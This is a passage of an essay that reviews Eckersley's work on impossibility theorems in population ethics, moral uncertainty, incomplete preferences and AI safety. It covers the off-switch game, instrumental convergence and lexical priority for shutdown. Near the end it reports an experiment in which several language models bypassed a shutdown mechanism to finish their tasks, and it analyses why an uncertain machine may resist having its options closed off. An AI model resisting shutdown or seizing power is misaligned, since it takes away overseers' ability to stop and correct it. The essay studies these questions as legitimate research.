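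But ranking by total welfare has worse implications. It ranks a population of 100 people in agony at −100 and 12,000 people at 1 above the ten people at 100, because the larger population's total is 2,000, twice that of the ten. Thomas finds this "Very Repugnant Conclusion" more troubling than the original, and Arrhenius built later theorems around it.

### No answer, or an unknown answer

Eckersley's two models fit different views of what the uncertainty is about. A partial order suits Parfit's view that for some pairs there is no fact about which is better, so more evidence could never fill the gap. An uncertain ordering suits the view that there is a correct complete ranking but we don't know it. Eckersley doesn't fully separate the two views, since he describes the gaps in a partial order as comparisons that "cannot be known with certainty".

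If a correct complete ranking exists, the impossibility theorem applies to it, and at least one of the four principles is false. In that case, an uncertain ordering leaves the paradox in place and represents our uncertainty about which principles are false. Philosophers had already been studying this kind of uncertainty, called moral uncertainty, and their usual way of handling it leads back to a utility function.

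The best-known proposal, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss at length, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each moral theory gives every option a score for how worthy of choice it is. We multiply each score by our credence in the theory, meaning the probability we give to its being right, and add up the results. Here are the four populations for someone with 90% credence in the average view and 10% in the total view, who takes both views' scores at face value:

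| Population | Average view | Total view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 | 190 |
| A+ | 1.1 | 11,010 | 1,102 |
| B | 2 | 20,020 | 2,004 |
| D | 3 | 30,030 | 3,006 |

Each population now has one number, so the ranking is complete and the theorem applies again. The ranking is the same as the total view's, even though that view had only a tenth of the credence. It therefore violates the Quality condition, just as it would if we had been sure of the total view.

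Lowering that credence helps only up to a certain population size. At one part in 301, A narrowly beats D, but this weighting is equivalent to the earlier formula of total welfare plus 300 times the average, and it fails in the same way once D is ten times larger. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, found that this pattern is systematic. As the number of lives at stake grows, the method pushes us towards the options that the total view and critical-level views favour, even if we think those theories unlikely. (A critical-level view counts each life's welfare minus a fixed threshold, like Broome's theory without the vagueness.) This happens in the example because differences between averages stay small however many people there are, while totals grow without limit.

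The average view may not be much of a counterweight in any case. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that it comes to agree with a critical-level view when enough people exist whom our choice doesn't affect. Suppose a billion other people live at welfare 2. Adding the ten people of A raises the overall average by about 980 billionths of a point, and adding the 10,010 people of D raises it by about 10,010 billionths, so the average view favours D. If the billion lived at welfare 5, it would favour A. The result therefore depends on everyone else's welfare, including that of people who died long ago.

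### Fanaticism

One theory swamping another is an instance of a wider problem called fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. Under a utilitarian theory with 99% credence, the left room scores −1 and the right −2. Under a duty-based theory with 1% credence, helping the visible person is a near-absolute obligation, and the left room scores −10,000 and the right −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right.

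They then give the first formal definition of fanaticism. A method is fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add new theories with a combined credence of at most k that alone determine the whole ranking. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small, because a new theory can outweigh all the others if the gaps between its scores are large enough.

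Szabo and colleagues offer two replacements. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme scores, up to a chosen share of credence at each end, so it resists fanatical theories only if they hold no more than that share. Ranking by the median score avoids fanaticism completely, but once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect, even if an option would be catastrophic according to them.

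Neither replacement avoids the population paradoxes, since both still produce a total order. With the credences in the table, the median follows the average view and ranks the populations A, D, B, A+. The total view no longer dominates, and the ranking violates Dominance Addition instead of Quality.

### A parliament of theories

Another idea is the moral parliament, in which moral theories have delegates who vote. Eckersley's objection to it is right if the parliament has to rank everything. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, defend a parliament for AI that doesn't have to rank everything.

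They worry that a capable AI might abandon good values after encountering a clever argument, especially the argument that our values are untrustworthy because natural selection shaped them. They would therefore give power to a group of AI systems with deliberately different outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The group would act only when agreement is high. An argument that misleads one member will probably not mislead all of them, so the group's usual mistake should be failing to act, which people can correct later. They propose testing this by showing three copies of GPT-4 fabricated evidence against the belief that early death is bad, and seeing whether all three vote to kill a hypothetical person for a slightly larger budget.

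Whether the parliament avoids going in a circle depends on how much agreement it requires. If the total view, the average view and the view that ranks by the best-off person have one seat each, majority voting can lead it in a circle. Starting from A, motions to move to A+ and then to B each pass by two votes to one. The move from B to D is unanimous, and a motion to return to A then passes by two to one. Dale and Saad mention both majority and consensus as possible thresholds, but for populations only consensus prevents circles in general. By Usiskin's result about voting, a threshold above three-quarters would prevent circles of four, but longer circles need higher thresholds.

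Under consensus, only the motion to move from B to D passes. This gives the parliament a partial order, so Eckersley's objection no longer applies, but the parliament will stay at A, A+ or D if it starts there. Dale and Saad accept that a large parliament requiring consensus might do almost nothing, and that members who debate could collude or fall into groupthink. Their approach also assumes that waiting is less dangerous than acting. They name combat as an exception, and autonomous weapons come first on Eckersley's list of systems that face these choices.

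## Can an AI act on an uncertain objective, and would it be safer?

Eckersley thinks the largest difficulty with partial orders is that the machine has to act, and its objective may not determine how. A parliament of theories can postpone a vote, but if hospital software postpones a decision about a scarce bed, it has in effect decided that nobody gets the bed tonight.

### Rules for a torn machine

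A machine that cannot rank its options could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search harder for something clearly better, or treat the unranked options as equally good. A very capable machine could also do research to rank the options. Eckersley admits none of these approaches is ideal but thinks some will be workable in some applications.

Searching would succeed in the running example if the machine found a way to give all 10,010 people a welfare of 102. Egalitarian Dominance ranks that option above A+, B and D, and by Dominance Addition it is no worse than A. Usually, no such option is feasible. Asking a supervisor is of limited help, since the supervisor's preferences can also be cyclic. The machine can treat unranked options as equally good when choosing between them, but it can't consistently believe that they are. In the partial order A ≥ D > B, with A+ unranked, recording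 A+ as equal to both D and B would imply that D and B are equal, which contradicts D > B.

A machine with an uncertain ordering can also use probabilities. In the mixture of four equally likely rankings, each step on the circle has a 75% chance of being right. A machine that always swaps what it has for whatever is probably better would go from A to A+, then to B, then to D, and back to A, with 75% confidence in each swap. If swaps cost money, it would return to A with less money than it started with.

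Eckersley suggests a more careful rule. The machine takes the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Each of the four populations comes first in exactly one ranking, so each has a 25% chance of being best. Because they are tied, the machine asks for supervision.

That seems the right result, but it depends on the machine seeing all four options at once. If A+ is missing, A has a 50% chance of being best and B and D have 25% each, so a machine with a 20-point margin picks A. If the options arrive one at a time, as budgets and policies mostly do, each comparison is 75 to 25, and the careful machine cycles through the options like the careless one.

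Another of his rules is to choose at random among the options that are sufficiently likely to be best, giving the likelier ones more weight. The machine will still break principles, but it won't systematically favour some objectives over others, and he compares this to how wise and cautious people react to hard dilemmas. The comparison is doubtful, because wise people seldom draw lots over who will exist. A machine that drew again at every decision could also undo its own work. It could avoid this by drawing one complete ranking at the start and keeping to it, but it would then behave exactly like a machine with a utility function.

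### Money pumps

Going round a circle at a loss is an example of a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. Philosophers and economists have used money pumps to argue that a rational agent's ranking can't have circles or gaps.

The choice of flats shows how the argument against gaps works. Someone is torn between the distant flat at $900 a month and the closer one at $1,100, and would still be torn if the distant one were $910. They start with the distant flat at $900 and swap it for the closer one, which their ranking permits because neither is better. They then swap the closer flat for the distant one at $910, which their ranking also permits. They now have the flat they began with, but pay $10 a month more.

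A standard reply is that the agent can remember the options it has passed up and refuse anything worse than one of them. After giving up the distant flat at $900, it turns down the same flat at $910 and stays in the closer one. The agent can always keep what it has, because that is never worse than anything it has passed up. It can also accept any offer better than what it has, because transitivity guarantees that such an offer isn't worse than anything it passed up earlier.

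The drawback is that choices then depend on history. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes two views of how to choose in stages. On the orthodox view, an agent works out what it will have most reason to do later and plans around that. On the less orthodox view, it settles on the best plan and keeps to it even when another choice now looks better. Refusing the $910 flat because of an offer that is no longer available is closer to the less orthodox view. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree with Thornley and other philosophers that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They propose building tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any overall utility function.

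Memory doesn't help the machine with the four-way mixture. Suppose it has gone from A to A+ to B and is now offered D. If it takes D, it ends up with something probably worse than the A it gave up. If it refuses, it keeps B, which is probably worse than D. Eckersley is right that uncertain orderings are a more flexible basis for decision rules, but a partial order is safer for a machine that chooses pair by pair.

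### Two conjectures about power

The paper ends with a claim about safety. Many fears about advanced AI rest on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would adopt the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources or disabling rivals. Eckersley attributes this convergence to conflict. Some person, company, government or other AI will probably act against almost any very specific goal, so an agent pursuing that goal has a reason to take away their power to interfere.

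He thinks that moral certainty is behind this. An agent that isn't sure how events should unfold has less reason to stop others from influencing them, and he sees the same pattern in politics, where totalitarian movements have often built on claims of moral certainty. He offers two conjectures:

- Totalitarian convergence: powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives, on which more is always better, will adopt sub-goals to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
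- Pluralistic non-convergence: powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do this, unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

"Almost all" allows for an objective intricately tuned to preserve every other agent, though Eckersley doubts such tuning is possible or even definable. He restricts the first conjecture to open-ended objectives because he thinks bounded ones are probably easier to make safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips might never stop checking its count. Eckersley answers that designers could round off the machine's estimated chance of success, or penalize it slightly for each further action.

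The exception in the pluralistic conjecture covers almost every case, because people who can switch a machine off threaten almost any objective it might have. Suppose a machine is uncertain whether to pursue total welfare, average welfare or the welfare of the best-off person. These objectives rank A and D differently, but the machine might do more good by any of them if it stayed on and controlled more resources. It would then be certain about the means despite being uncertain about the goal. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of agreement between objectives, so uncertainty about the goal can't be enough to prevent it.

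### When a machine has a reason to defer

Uncertainty about what people want is more promising. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the off-switch game, in which a robot aims only to satisfy its user's preferences but doesn't know exactly what they are. The robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the user, who then either approves the plan or switches the robot off.

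Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the user if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and doing nothing is worth 0. The table gives the expected value of acting at once and of deferring to three kinds of user.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Defer to a user who never errs | Defer to a user who errs 10% of the time | Defer to a user who is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
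| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The robot does better to defer at 60% confidence, even to a user who sometimes errs, but to overrule that user at 95%. With these payoffs, deferring is better only while the user is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a general version in which the robot learns the user's preferences from a set of pairwise choices. If the user never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, but a robot that is certain still won't defer if asking has any downside. If the user sometimes errs, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, so uncertainty is necessary for deference, though it may not be enough. They also simulated 1,000 users with random preferences, who each supplied 30 noisy comparisons.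 A robot that kept only its best estimate of the user's preferences never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

The robot therefore defers less over time. As it observes more of the user's choices, its uncertainty shrinks, but the user keeps making mistakes at the same rate. This is harmless if the robot has learned what the user wants, but dangerous if it is confident and wrong, which is the case the off switch is for. Benavoli and colleagues also concede Garber and colleagues' objection that the guarantee can fail when the robot and the user hold different beliefs about the world.

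Doubt that the supervisor can resolve disappears as the robot learns, but the uncertainty in Eckersley's theorems lasts, because no amount of data about people's choices will make the four principles consistent. That lasting uncertainty gives the robot no reason to think the supervisor knows better. A supervisor who is just as unsure about population ethics is like the user who is guessing, and at 60% confidence the robot does better to act than to ask. The robot could still defer because people have a right to decide, but its designers would have to put that into its objective separately.

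The off-switch game also supports the paper's subtitle less than it may seem to. The robot ranks its three options by their expected value to the user, so it has a utility function in the ordinary sense. It defers because it is uncertain about that value, but it can still compare every pair of options.

### Keeping options open

Uncertainty can also make a machine less safe. Suppose one of two outcomes is worth 10 and the other nothing, and the machine thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. It expects 5 if it chooses now and 10 if it can first find out which is better. So it should give up as much as 5 to keep both options open, and it has the same reason to resist anyone about to close one off. A machine that already knows which outcome is better doesn't have this reason to resist.

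Gallow found a related bias in a different setting. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what she will probably choose. In a one-off choice between two acts, neither is more likely than the other. But three biases appear when there are more acts or several stages. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, often more likely to preserve her present desires, and more likely to make choices that allow more choices later. For example, if she is offered ten prizes, one each day, and can take only one, there is a one-in-ten chance that she likes the first best, so she will probably wait.

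Sia, however, knows exactly what she wants, and the bias towards waiting is a prediction we make about her without knowing her desires. Eckersley's conjectures are about an agent that is itself unsure of its objective. Such an agent can deliberately keep its options open, provided it expects to learn something. An agent with a partial order may believe there is nothing to learn, as Parfit did about some comparisons, and then it gains nothing by waiting or asking.

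A tendency to keep options open is far from a tendency to disempower people. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, the bias towards more choices makes her more likely to play, so it is not a bias towards survival. Getting rid of humans might even leave her with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

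Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reaches a similar conclusion about the best-known theorems in this area, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorems consider the ways of shuffling any given assignment of rewards among the states an agent can reach. When one act leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, it is the better choice under at least as many shuffles as the other is. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is the better choice under most shuffles.

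Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. By the same theorem, most shuffles now favour entering Dreamland. If we doubt that a clever agent would enter, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then we should also doubt that we can learn much about shutdown by counting states. Thorstad adds that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and fairness.

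These criticisms weaken the case for totalitarian convergence but don't refute it, because the claim covers almost all objectives of a certain kind, while a random draw of desires includes many that aren't open-ended. The bank example also suggests a source of restraint other than uncertainty. Someone who can rank every outcome and has no doubts about the ranking can still refrain from robbing banks because they care about several things.

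### Torn users and the off switch

Benavoli and colleagues give a reason for letting a system represent incomparability. Developers commonly collect preferences by showing someone two answers and requiring a choice. A person who has two conflicting standards and no fixed way of weighing them may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person, though fully rational, will look error-prone to the system, and a system that is certain of its estimate will then avoid their supervision.

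Their remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. They don't cite Eckersley's paper, but this addresses his complaint that existing systems have no way to record that a person is torn. It also ensures that deferring to a rational user is never dominated, meaning that no alternative beats it outright. This guarantee is modest because it permits the robot to defer without ruling out other choices, which may be undominated too.

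Incomparability does not solve the shutdown problem, so they turn to a different approach. They discuss a 2025 experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down when they started the next one. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's requests.

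Nobody had written a ranking of all outcomes into these models, so leaving out such a ranking is not enough to make a system easy to stop. It also isn't clear that their behaviour reflects a single hidden ranking. The smaller models that Song and colleagues tested became much less consistent once they could see their own recent choices.

Benavoli and colleagues first consider rewarding the robot for obeying a shutdown instruction. If obedience is worth 100 and each finished task is worth 3, then 34 unfinished tasks outweigh it. If obedience is worth infinitely much, every obedient option has the same infinite value, and the robot can't rank good work above bad. They therefore give obedience lexical priority, so that no number of tasks can outweigh it. The robot compares its options by obedience first, and by the quality of its work only to break ties.

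They acknowledge that such priorities, like Lexical Totalism, have trouble handling risk. A robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive could kill someone. They think shutdown is an easier case, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a qualified pilot back up the autopilot. They leave the question of how to build this priority into a real system to later work.

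A lexical ranking of this sort leaves no options unranked. Designers could leave the tasks below the shutdown instruction partly unranked, but the robot stops when told because its objective is completely certain on that point. In the pluralistic conjecture, by contrast, uncertainty itself was supposed to restrain a powerful machine.

### What others have made of the paper

Nobody appears to have published a full-length reply to Eckersley, or a proof or disproof of either conjecture. Other writers mostly cite the paper to support larger projects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list it among earlier criticisms of the idea that aligning AI means satisfying human preferences. They propose instead that a system follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

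Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cites the impossibility results as part of his argument that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer. The results are weak evidence for this, because a contradiction among moral principles limits what we can consistently ask a machine to do but doesn't show that we couldn't stop the machine.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) makes the most practical use of Eckersley's work. It is a guide to building AI for organisations with fiduciary duties. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a doctor, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for someone else. For systems that serve several people with conflicting interests, Benthall and Shekman cite Eckersley for the option of a partially ordered objective, and they allow for one in the rest of their procedure.

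The law already has ways to handle the gaps. A duty of impartiality forbids a trustee to favour one beneficiary out of self-interest or favouritism, but it leaves room for discretion because it doesn't require equal treatment. The prudent investor rule instead closes the gap by requiring trustees to follow modern portfolio theory, whatever an individual beneficiary might prefer. However, a fiduciary's clients already exist, and serving them seldom involves deciding how many people there will be. The population paradoxes that led Eckersley to propose partial orders therefore rarely arise in the problem to which Benthall and Shekman apply them, which is mostly about conflicting interests.
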